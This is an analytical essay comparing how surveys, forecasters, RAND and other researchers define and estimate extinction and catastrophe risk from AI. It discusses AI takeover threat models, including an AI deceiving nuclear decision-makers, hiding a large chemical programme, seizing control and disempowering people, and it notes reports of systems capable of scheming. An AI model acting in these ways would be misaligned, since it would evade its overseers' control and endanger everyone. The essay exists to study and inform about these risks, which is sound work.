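After the tournament, the institute asked some of the participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arisen by 2070. The experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, compared with 2% for experts from the same subset in the tournament. The superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.225% to 1%. The assumption probably accounts for much of the increase, but the question had also changed in other ways. As Hadshar notes, the new question did not define extinction. It also did not require AI to be the cause, so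 extinction through nuclear war would have counted.

In a 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them how likely an "existential catastrophe" was by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Because the institute selected participants for their disagreement and asked about a wider outcome than extinction, the 20% does not show that experts had become more worried since the year before, when they gave 3%.

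The Forecasting Research Institute used the 10% threshold again when it surveyed its expert panel in May and June 2026. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Neither estimate is directly comparable to the 2022 figure of 12%, which did not depend on a scenario.

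The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, so the institute could calculate what share of the total each person attributed to AI. The median expert's share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI was hard to imagine. Others considered the remaining routes substantial risks without AI. The two groups disagreed at least partly about when a catastrophe counts as caused by AI.

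The form in which people answer can matter even more than the outcome they are asked about. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment from the tournament report in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. In the discussion below Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of the institute's employees doubted that the effect would be as large among the tournament's participants, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates drastically. Both points are reasonable, and only a similar experiment on experts would settle the question.

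Forecasters' track records do not yet help anyone choose between the groups' figures. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk.

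### A million deaths or $100 billion

A survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland produced much higher percentages for a much nearer date. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a three-round study of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions repeatedly and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. They still put five risks above 10% if practical safety measures were taken.

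"Catastrophic" had a lower threshold here than in the forecasting tournament. According to *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the researchers' announcement, an outcome qualified if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible effects on the scale of civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute requires about 800 times as many deaths, and the other two conditions here require none. The flash crash of 2010 might have qualified if losses on paper count. The lower threshold helps explain why false information ranked among the five risks with the most severe expected harms, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

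At least one news report left out the money. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause "mass harm that could kill millions" within five years. A reader could easily take this as a forecast of mass death. It would be wrong to call it a forecast of extinction, because the researchers had not asked about extinction.

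The MIT and Queensland experts' figure of more than 10% for 2030 looks much closer to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 results when the thresholds are similar. The institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid progress, but gave a 62% chance by 2050 to a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If that event happened, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15%, though combining medians in this way is crude, and the MIT and Queensland experts were judging 24 risks separately.

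### What p(doom) measures

Outside formal surveys, people in AI often give a single number for their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". This is their personal estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and each speaker decides what counts as a catastrophe. *2022 AI expert survey results* uses the term for AI Impacts' direct questions, where doom includes disempowerment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the term two meanings on the same page. The main text describes p(doom) as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, while a footnote quotes Wikipedia's broader definition, the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes" from AI.

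Lists of these numbers hide such differences. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a range from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, two writers on AI risk. These people may have had different events in mind, so their estimates may not be comparable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for avoiding extinction, cites Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", a phrase that would also fit a disaster that most people survived.

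One person's estimate can depend heavily on which outcome is being estimated. In a 2023 podcast interview, Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and something closer to a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used the first figure in its headline and TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* used the second, so readers of the two headlines might reasonably have thought that Christiano had changed his mind.

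He then published a post that separated the outcomes, partly because people had misinterpreted the numbers from a podcast. He defined "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "takeover" as a world governed by AI systems that don't share human values or care much about helping people.

| Outcome | Christiano's guess |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| AI systems take over, including systems that other AI builds later | 22% |
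| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for any reason within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Of the 46%, 22 points come from takeover and 9 from deaths without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war. The remaining 15 come from other permanent mistakes during a period of rapid change, such as a lasting dystopia or people "driving ourselves crazy". More than half of the chance of a ruined future therefore comes from something other than takeover, and most people survive in half of the takeover cases.

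Christiano also noted that AI might speed up technological change so much that something else kills people soon afterwards. He would not call that dying "from AI", though he doubted most people would find the distinction comforting. His 20% estimate for mass death includes such cases. His estimate for mass death caused by AI would therefore be lower, but the post does not give one.

His estimates also took into account the efforts he expected people to make to prevent a takeover. If nobody made any effort, he thought the chance that human-built systems would take over was about 50% instead of 15%. The 50% from the podcast is a different estimate, the chance of doom in the world he expected.

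He warned readers not to take any of the numbers too seriously. He wrote that they had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. But he gave the 11% and 46% figures in the same post, so the difference between them reflects the different outcomes they describe rather than day-to-day variation in his estimates.

None of the figures is quite a probability of extinction. Christiano told a reader who asked that "most humans" meant more than half. He had labelled the 9 points for deaths without a takeover "additional extinction probability", but admitted he had assumed, without much thought, that extinction was about as likely as most people dying. He gave no estimate of the chance that everyone dies in a takeover.

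## RAND's test of three pathways to extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy during the cold war, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by its researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They examined whether AI could kill every human, so they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left some people alive as extinction.

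In the RAND study, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to work out in detail how AI could cause human extinction, rather than estimate its probability as the surveys had. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team doubted whether forecasts of a 0–10% chance of extinction by 2100 were much use for making policy or reducing risk. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

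### A hypothesis that one scenario could refute

The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might have. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it, because the next one might be convincing.

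The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easier to defend, because the hypothesis stands even if the researchers can't tell whether a scenario would kill everyone. If they had instead started with the claim that humanity would survive anything an AI could do, the same result would have been a reason to doubt that claim. So the fact that RAND's hypothesis mostly held up doesn't show that extinction is impossible.

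The researchers chose nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, three threats that people commonly regard as existential. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, calls the work wargames and simulations, but Vermeer describes it as an analysis of how AI might exploit each threat. For each threat, it matters both whether it could kill everyone and whether AI could cause it, and the answers often differed.

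| Pathway | Could the hazard kill everyone? | What AI would have to do | The team's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not with today's weapons | Influence or take over decisions to launch | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Possibly, if something also killed isolated survivors | Create and spread the pathogens, then reach the survivors | Cannot rule it out |
| Deliberate warming | Yes | Organise chemical production on a vast scale and hide it | A true extinction threat, but AI's part is unclear |

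### Nuclear war

Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI could launch them all, some people would probably survive and might rebuild the species. The explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. The warheads would also produce less of the ash that causes nuclear winter than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, even if they were detonated over the places with the most fuel to burn.

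The meteor gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't establish how much ash humans could survive. The finding also depends on the size of the present stockpile. According to The Debrief, Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, told a panel that today's weapons probably couldn't cause human extinction, but that a country could build an arsenal that plausibly would "if it really wanted to".

RAND's doubts about this pathway are mainly about whether nuclear weapons could cause human extinction. The study describes three ways AI could lead to their use: a government could give AI models a part in its nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI could gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems. The deception might involve propaganda about an adversary or falsified technical data. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory,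 a group that works on these dangers, points out that the researchers considered both deception and unauthorised control serious risks. An AI could therefore start a cataclysmic nuclear war without meeting RAND's test for an extinction threat.

### Pathogens and the people they don't reach

A pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's population of about 8.2 billion would leave about 820,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the pathogen would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity, or all but one person in 1.6 million.

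This calculation treats 99.99% as the share of all humans who die. But a pathogen can kill only the people it infects. If *u* is the share of people it never reaches and *d* is the share of infected people who die, the number of survivors is 8.2 billion × [*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *d*)]. Some illustrative values show which of the two matters more:

| Share of people never infected | Survivors if 99.99% of the infected die | Survivors if all the infected die |
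|---|---|---|
| None | 820,000 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 1.6 million | 820,000 |
| 0.1% | 9 million | 8.2 million |
| 1% | 83 million | 82 million |

If even one person in a thousand escapes infection, making the pathogen deadlier hardly changes the total. Vermeer's team reached a similar conclusion without the formula. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, so an AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

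The survivors' circumstances also matter. If everyone caught a disease that killed 99.99% of them, a city of a million would have 100 survivors, most of them strangers to one another. An island the disease never reached would still have its families, boats and working farms. Vermeer's estimate that a few thousand people could revive the species is more plausible for people living on such an island than for the same number scattered over several continents.

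An AI would have difficulty killing the last communities because the pandemic would already have killed the people who keep its machines running. The researchers expected that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". They could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. In Scientific American, Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, which sounds more alarming but is consistent with that finding.

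### Deliberate warming

Vermeer's team did not think AI could cause extinction by accelerating ordinary climate change, because people would move to places that were still habitable, even if that meant the poles. However, some industrial gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide and remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimated that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual production of plastic, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans.

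Warming on this scale would reach even isolated communities, such as remote islands that could keep out a pathogen by turning away ships. No one could wait it out, because the gases would take centuries to break down. The researchers wrote that the scenario "does present a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

The falsification is only "potential" because RAND also found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". Its hypothesis was about AI, and people could in principle make the gases without it. Of the three hazards, this one could most clearly kill everyone, but RAND had the least idea of what AI would add to it. To make the gases, an AI would have to organise an enormous manufacturing programme while hiding its purpose, its actions and their effects. Even if it spread production over ten years, it would need to make tens of megatons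 a year.

### Using several methods at once

The individual findings may understate the danger, because an attacker could combine methods. The Sociable reports that the researchers thought a pathogen might not need to be more than 99% lethal if an attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. Nuclear weapons alone fail because people are so numerous and dispersed, and a pandemic would leave far fewer people to target.

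They also noted that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. Suppose an AI killed nearly everyone and an unrelated famine killed the rest a century later. The AI's attack would have been an essential part of the cause, but whether to call this extinction "from AI" depends on how long a chain of events one accepts, which can't be determined from RAND's calculations about immediate survivors.

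### What an AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI's attempt at extinction would fail unless the AI had all four of the following:

- an objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as nuclear launch systems or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it

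The objective is a motive rather than a capability, and the team asked only whether an AI could succeed. They therefore assumed a hostile objective and did not estimate how likely an AI was to have one. They concluded that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer adds that someone might plausibly create an AI with all four properties "perhaps even unintentionally", so the AI would have to cause extinction deliberately, even if its makers never intended it.

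If all four are necessary, each can serve as an indicator of growing danger. On the first and third, Vermeer notes that developers are already trying to build more autonomous AI and have observed systems capable of scheming and deception. Robotics is the field to watch for physical control and independence from human maintainers. In a separate paper, RAND warned that millions of robots might be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Such indicators would need thresholds to be useful, since a robot that can deliver a parcel may be unable to repair a power station. Moon later co-wrote *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026), which takes a more mathematical approach to measuring risk and derives three indicators from models of populations and ecosystems.

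The requirement that AI survive without humans fits some pathways better than others. After a pandemic, an AI would have to remain active to find the last surviving communities. But gases already in the atmosphere would go on warming the planet even if every computer stopped. The study's minimum requirements for deliberate warming are an extinction objective, large-scale chemical production and concealment, and they don't include surviving without people. Vermeer's claim that an AI would need all four properties may therefore be too strong for the pathway that came closest to refuting his hypothesis.

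### AI as an attacker with familiar weapons

The four requirements describe AI as an agent that wants everyone dead and uses known hazards. This is much narrower than "extinction risk from AI" in the 2023 statement, which could include AI as a tool or as a risk factor. RAND's researchers did consider human attackers, and the Observatory quotes their view that "a variety of human actors" could plausibly carry out an attack with a new pathogen in the future. But in a misuse case, people could supply the objective and do the physical work themselves, so the AI would not need to meet all four requirements.

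RAND had divided the risks differently a year earlier. Its assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security (RAND, 2024) listed AI as one of six threats, alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change. The pandemic category included pandemics resulting from synthetic biology, so an engineered pandemic that AI helped to cause could come under either heading. In the 2025 study, the pathogen is the hazard and AI is the agent that uses it.

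The literal definition of extinction also leaves out permanent disempowerment, which other RAND researchers have taken seriously. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) includes a scenario called "The AGI Coup", in which the development of artificial general intelligence disempowers both the United States and its adversaries. Dr Boudreaux, also of RAND, said on the panel with Geist that the existential risk of AI included people ceasing to "engage in meaningful human activity". Vermeer's results have no bearing on how likely either outcome is.

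Given this view of AI, Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would help whether the attacker was an AI, a government or a terrorist group, and they resemble existing controls on nuclear and biological weapons. He also supports AI safety research, partly because it would reduce less severe but more certain harms.

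His argument against stopping AI development has a weaker connection to the study. He writes that a shutdown "makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI", and that people do care. But someone could value those benefits highly and still accept a delay to make AI safer. How much delay is worthwhile depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, and the team chose not to estimate the likelihood.

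### The Observatory's case for loss of control

The month after RAND's study was published, the Existential Risk Observatory replied that the researchers had tested the wrong step. It argued that an AI seeking power could gain control first and then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

The Observatory gave the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which it said killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, which had nine million inhabitants, then surrendered, so the attackers gained control of the country by killing about 0.01% of its people. The Observatory added that an AI might need even less force if it could manipulate what people believed or pay them to do what it wanted.

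A commenter, JanJoar, replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that a critic of RAND should first name a strategy that would work. He also objected that loss of control does not make it easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, and that the Observatory was changing the standard, since RAND had deliberately considered only methods capable of causing extinction.

He was told that control does make killing easier. Whoever controls a population can order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a pretext. The reply cited historical genocides as evidence that this does not take advanced technology. An AI that had permanently secured control would also have time to hunt down isolated communities over decades, or to build the robots it needed before it attacked.

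This is a good reply to part of RAND's argument. Two of the four requirements, control over physical systems and the ability to deceive people, are difficult mainly because humans are in charge and would try to stop the AI. Without effective human opposition, the AI would have much less to hide. But the Observatory's argument still depends on the AI wanting extinction, as the Observatory acknowledges with the phrase "if desired". The Dutch example shows that gaining control can take few deaths, but most of the population survived the occupation, so it doesn't show that the new rulers would then kill everyone. An AI already securely in control would also have one less reason to kill people, because they could no longer threaten it.

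Two months after the extinction study, RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which discusses how to prepare for the earlier step, loss of control. Its definition of loss of control does not require the AI to have a goal of extinction. The two studies therefore cover different parts of a possible chain of events, and neither covers how an AI that is in control would come to decide to kill everyone.

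The Observatory was less fair about the findings of Vermeer's team. It gave their main conclusion as "It turns out it is very hard for AI to kill us all", but left out Vermeer's qualification that extinction by AI was "not completely out of the realm of possibility". It also wrote that the team had judged extinction highly unlikely on all three pathways, although they had called deliberate warming a true extinction threat. It acknowledged that the full study was more nuanced than Vermeer's article, and it praised the researchers for concentrating on what AI could do.

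### Pathways outside the three

The Observatory's other main complaint was that the researchers had tried to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves, and gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Vermeer mentions that some people expect a superintelligence to use new technology such as nanotechnology, but his team did not test that idea.

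The hypothesis was about every scenario that anyone could describe, so three cases cannot establish it, even if all three fail. A serious mechanism can go unnoticed for decades, as nuclear winter did in Ord's example. JanJoar's demand for a named method is still reasonable, because the mere possibility of an unknown one does not show that extinction is likely.

Part of RAND's reasoning also applies to methods it did not examine. Any hazard would have to kill people who are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, so most imaginable weapons would be inadequate on their own. This reasoning is much less reassuring about anything that changes conditions everywhere at once, as the greenhouse gases would.

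An AI might also change conditions everywhere without wanting to exterminate people, as in Bostrom's example of the giant calculator. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) considers a superintelligence that uses the planet's resources for its own ends "without regard for humanity's existence". RAND found that extinction was not plausible without an actor who intended it, but this finding applied to "the three scenarios examined in this study". An AI that caused extinction through indifference would not need the first of RAND's four requirements, the intent to cause extinction, though it would still need enormous physical power, and people would presumably try to stop it once they noticed.

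Extinction might not require a single AI with a plan. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, includes harm from unanticipated interactions among many AI systems. The essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), published by Imagining the Digital Future, allows for a gradual route to human disempowerment and extinction as well as a sudden one. Anyone arguing for these routes still has to explain how the last people would die, the question RAND's researchers asked about their three pathways.

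## Two ways to classify the pathways: by intention and by speed

RAND's researchers began with three hazards and asked what an AI would have to do with each. Two other schemes classify AI catastrophes, one by who, if anyone, meant to kill people, and the other by whether the catastrophe happens suddenly or builds up over years. Both include catastrophes that don't involve a hostile machine and outcomes that some people would survive.

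### Five possible culprits

People who hear that AI might cause human extinction often ask how. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, describes several scenarios in response. Critch and Tsimerman suspected that many people find such scenarios plausible but feel odd raising them, and they hoped that writing some down would build public support for prevention.

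Their subject is omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, whether or not anyone intended it. Omnicide can stop short of extinction, because "almost all" allows for survivors. A pandemic that killed 99.99% of humanity would surely count as omnicide. The authors don't say how many people could survive, and in one place they write "most or all" instead.

Extinction can also happen without omnicide. If people came to prefer AI companions to human partners and stopped having children, humanity could die out without anyone being killed. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out infertility and falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt and therefore arguably more urgent to prevent. They apologise in case the omission is "a conceptual or moral failing".

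They sort omnicides with a decision tree. The first question is whether the deaths resulted from an intent to kill. If not, the omnicide is unintentional. If so, the second question is whose intent it was: a state's, another institution's, individuals' or an AI system's. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches, in that order. For example, if a government and a rogue AI both set out to kill people, the resulting omnicide is classified under states.

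This rule stops the categories from overlapping, but it also makes their order matter. AI comes last, so its category contains only omnicides that cannot be traced to a human intent to kill. Someone who put AI first would classify more of the same scenarios as "killing by AI".

Under another rule, an omnicide counts as intentional even if the killers wanted only some people dead. The paper compares this to "transferred intent" in homicide law. By the paper's description, if one intentional murder causes mass killing as collateral damage, the whole event is mass murder. Similarly, a state that bombed its enemy's cities and so caused a famine that killed nearly everyone would have committed intentional omnicide.

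Critch and Tsimerman call the five categories exhaustive. Every omnicide must be either unintended or intended by a state, another institution, a few individuals or a machine. They add that preventing all five is logically necessary for human survival. That isn't quite right, since an omnicide by their definition could leave survivors. Preventing all five also wouldn't be enough, since people could still die out through infertility.

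Critch had used a similar tree in *TASRA*, which he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They adapted it from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start with a failure and keep dividing its possible causes until every case is covered. The tree divides all harms from AI on the scale of a whole society into six types, based on whether a unified group was responsible for creating the technology and whether that group expected a large effect, expected harm, intended harm, or was acting for a government.

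That earlier tree has no branch for an AI system's own intentions. A rogue system that killed everyone might fall under "worse than expected", a heading that describes its makers' mistake. In the 2025 tree, the system itself can be responsible. This difference affects the meaning of "extinction risk from AI", because the same deaths can count as human error in one tree and as a killing by AI in the other.

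### What a culprit explains

Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each category with a story. The story for the unintentional category begins in 2026, when companies hand their correspondence to language models. Humanoid robots then become common as assistants and friends, and some countries give them legal rights, including the right to hold office. By 2030 fleets of unionised robots have joined the workforce, and robots soon do most of the world's producing and consuming. Humans become a poor minority with few votes. Covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food, so most people starve or die from pollution that doesn't affect machines.

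The omnicide in this story is probably unintentional. Nobody plans to kill humanity, and most people die when farming ends, which would have happened even if nobody had protested. But the tree's first question is harder to answer than it looks, because the machines also kill violent protesters "as pests", and under the rule about transferred intent, that could seem to make the omnicide intentional.

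In the story about states, automation makes each country more self-sufficient, so countries trade less and have less to lose from a war. They guard their borders with tens of millions of drones and program them to strike back when a rival crosses a "red line". The drones overreact to one violation and cross one of the rival's red lines, which sets off a larger response. Leaders want to stop but would look weak to their citizens if they did. The machines keep fighting even as the populations die.

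The paper classes this scenario as intentional omnicide by states, though the governments in it had promoted drone warfare partly because it would spare human lives. Whether they intended to kill anyone depends on whether programming an automatic counterattack counts as intending to kill.

| Who intends to kill | What happens | What kills people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over the economy and outvote humans | Starvation and pollution |
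| States | Automated defences escalate a conflict | A global drone war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments | Pathogens released by one company |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds | Unspecified attacks |
| AI systems | Two systems seize power and build an economy that doesn't need people | A war, after which the systems use the survivors as raw material |

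The third column describes how the deaths would occur, which depends little on who is responsible. A pathogen could appear in every row, since it could leak from a laboratory, or a government, a company, a cult or an AI system could release it. The list covers everyone who might be responsible, but it may not include every weapon or accident.

Critch and Russell acknowledged in *TASRA* that a taxonomy can be exhaustive but useless. For example, sorting risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every risk. They thought a taxonomy was useful only if it revealed new risks or suggested helpful interventions.

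The five culprits partly pass that test. Deterring a government, regulating a company and controlling an AI system are different tasks, and someone who worried only about rogue AI would overlook the first two. But some defences depend on the hazard, such as a vaccine, which works against a pathogen whether a cult or an AI released it.

The story about individuals is the least informative because it doesn't explain how a small group could kill everyone. The terrorists practise in a simulator until they have solved all the problems with their plan, and then they carry it out.

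The robot economy and AI takeover stories explain extinction better because they include a reason why isolated communities might not survive. In both, machines take over the land or living matter that people need, so no one has to hunt down every survivor. RAND's researchers found extinction implausible without an actor who intended it, but they did not examine an economy that stops growing food.

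### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

The robot economy also differs from the other stories in its pace. No single day decides humanity's fate. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes this kind of difference the basis of her classification. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe:

- On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential.
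- On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

The first hypothesis names extinction as one possible result, but the second does not mention it.

She presents the decisive view as the conventional one and cites Ord. He used "catastrophe" only for "a single decisive event" and excluded sets of events that merely add up to something bad. She grants that Ord described climate change as a gradual process, though not in a discussion of AI.

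Ord and Kasirzadeh may disagree less than they seem to. Ord called an existential catastrophe "the point where we failed", and a slow process can have such a point, when the last chance to reverse it passes. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also ends with a single event, the trigger. They differ mainly over what to call the cause, which on Ord's view would be the moment recovery became impossible and on Kasirzadeh's would be the years of damage that allowed a modest shock to make it so.

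Her causal account comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts somewhere, perhaps as a fault in one AI model, and spreads to whatever depends on that model. Its effects grow when other systems build on the faulty output, or when they feed back into the system where the disturbance began. Each disruption also leaves society less able to correct the next one. Eventually the whole system reaches a threshold where one more small shock suddenly changes it.

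Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which an AI-driven cyberattack does severe damage because the world is already fragile. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then the attack cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

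Her decisive and accumulative routes differ in the source of the disruption as well as its speed. Decisive disruption comes from one superintelligence that can reach almost every part of society, while accumulative disruption comes from many ordinary systems, each of which affects only some sectors until their effects combine.

If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the usual division between present harms and existential risk is mistaken, because disinformation and mass surveillance could be part of the pathway to an existential catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, told CNN in 2023 that his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". Some critics of that year's one-sentence statement made a similar division, but wanted attention for harms that were already happening.

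This makes the risk broader but harder to measure. Kasirzadeh restricts her hypothesis to "critically significant" social harms but leaves open where the threshold lies. Until someone sets it, people can describe almost any serious harm from AI as a contribution to existential risk, and others will have no good way to test the claim.

### Losing influence without a collapse

A gradual catastrophe doesn't need a trigger or a breakdown. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a world in which the economy and the state work very well, but no longer for people. They keep functioning without human help, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario society fails because its systems stop functioning.

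According to the paper, large institutions serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people in order to function. The paper argues that the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society whose institutions could run without people.

People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies have a reason to supply those things. In the United States, pay for labour accounts for about 60% of GDP and consumer spending for about 70%. If AI systems do most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that keep human workers will lose business to those that don't. Wages largely disappear, and companies shift production towards whoever still has money. The process can begin before AI is good enough to replace people, because workers stop learning skills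 they expect to become worthless.

Harmful cultural ideas can spread widely, but until now they have needed human followers, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produced ideas and passed them to one another, an ideology could survive even if it was disastrous for every human who encountered it.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs loyal security forces, because they can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore give their citizens less attention. A government that taxed AI companies and had automated police would need its citizens even less, and it might be able to prevent an uprising.

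Using one of these systems to repair another could be difficult. If a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to everyone who had lost a job, it would help those citizens economically but weaken them politically, because they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of their profits lobbying against restrictions.

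All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Making individual systems obedient, the aim of much AI safety research, would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

In relative disempowerment, the milder form of this outcome, people may be richer than today while their share of wealth and power shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, the more extreme form, they may struggle to get food and other necessities, or lose all say in how they live. People in this condition have been compared to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

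### Do the gradual routes end in extinction?

Although the cattle in that comparison are alive, Kulveit and colleagues also write that gradual disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". They reason that the loss of influence would be global and permanent, and that human flourishing requires a substantial share of the world's resources.

The argument that AI could cause extinction starts from the fact that murderous regimes of the past still needed people to run them, and eventually failed if they could not support basic human needs. AI might remove this safeguard, because a fully automated economy would not need people. If a field was worth more for powering computers than for growing wheat, there would be no market incentive to keep growing wheat there.

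Competition for land would also affect people everywhere, including communities that could hide from a war or a pandemic. In a story from *TASRA*, automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing supply one another until they no longer need people as workers or customers. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air. By the time everyone sees the danger, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't simply switch them off.

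In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimated a 50% chance, in addition to other risks, that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. He placed most of that probability in the 2030s, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. A gradual pathway could therefore still be too fast for later generations to have time to respond.

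The argument against extinction is that people can be powerless and still have enough to eat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy grows a hundredfold while the human share of income falls from 100% to 1%. Humans would be an insignificant part of the economy, but their total income would be the same as before and could still support them.

But land doesn't grow with the economy. If machines have 99% of the income, they can bid up the price of farmland until people can't afford it, even though human incomes haven't fallen. People's survival would then depend on whether anything protects the resources they need from the highest bidder. A law or a guaranteed ration might do so, as long as whoever holds power continues to honour it. Permanent dependence of that kind would count as disempowerment, but not extinction.

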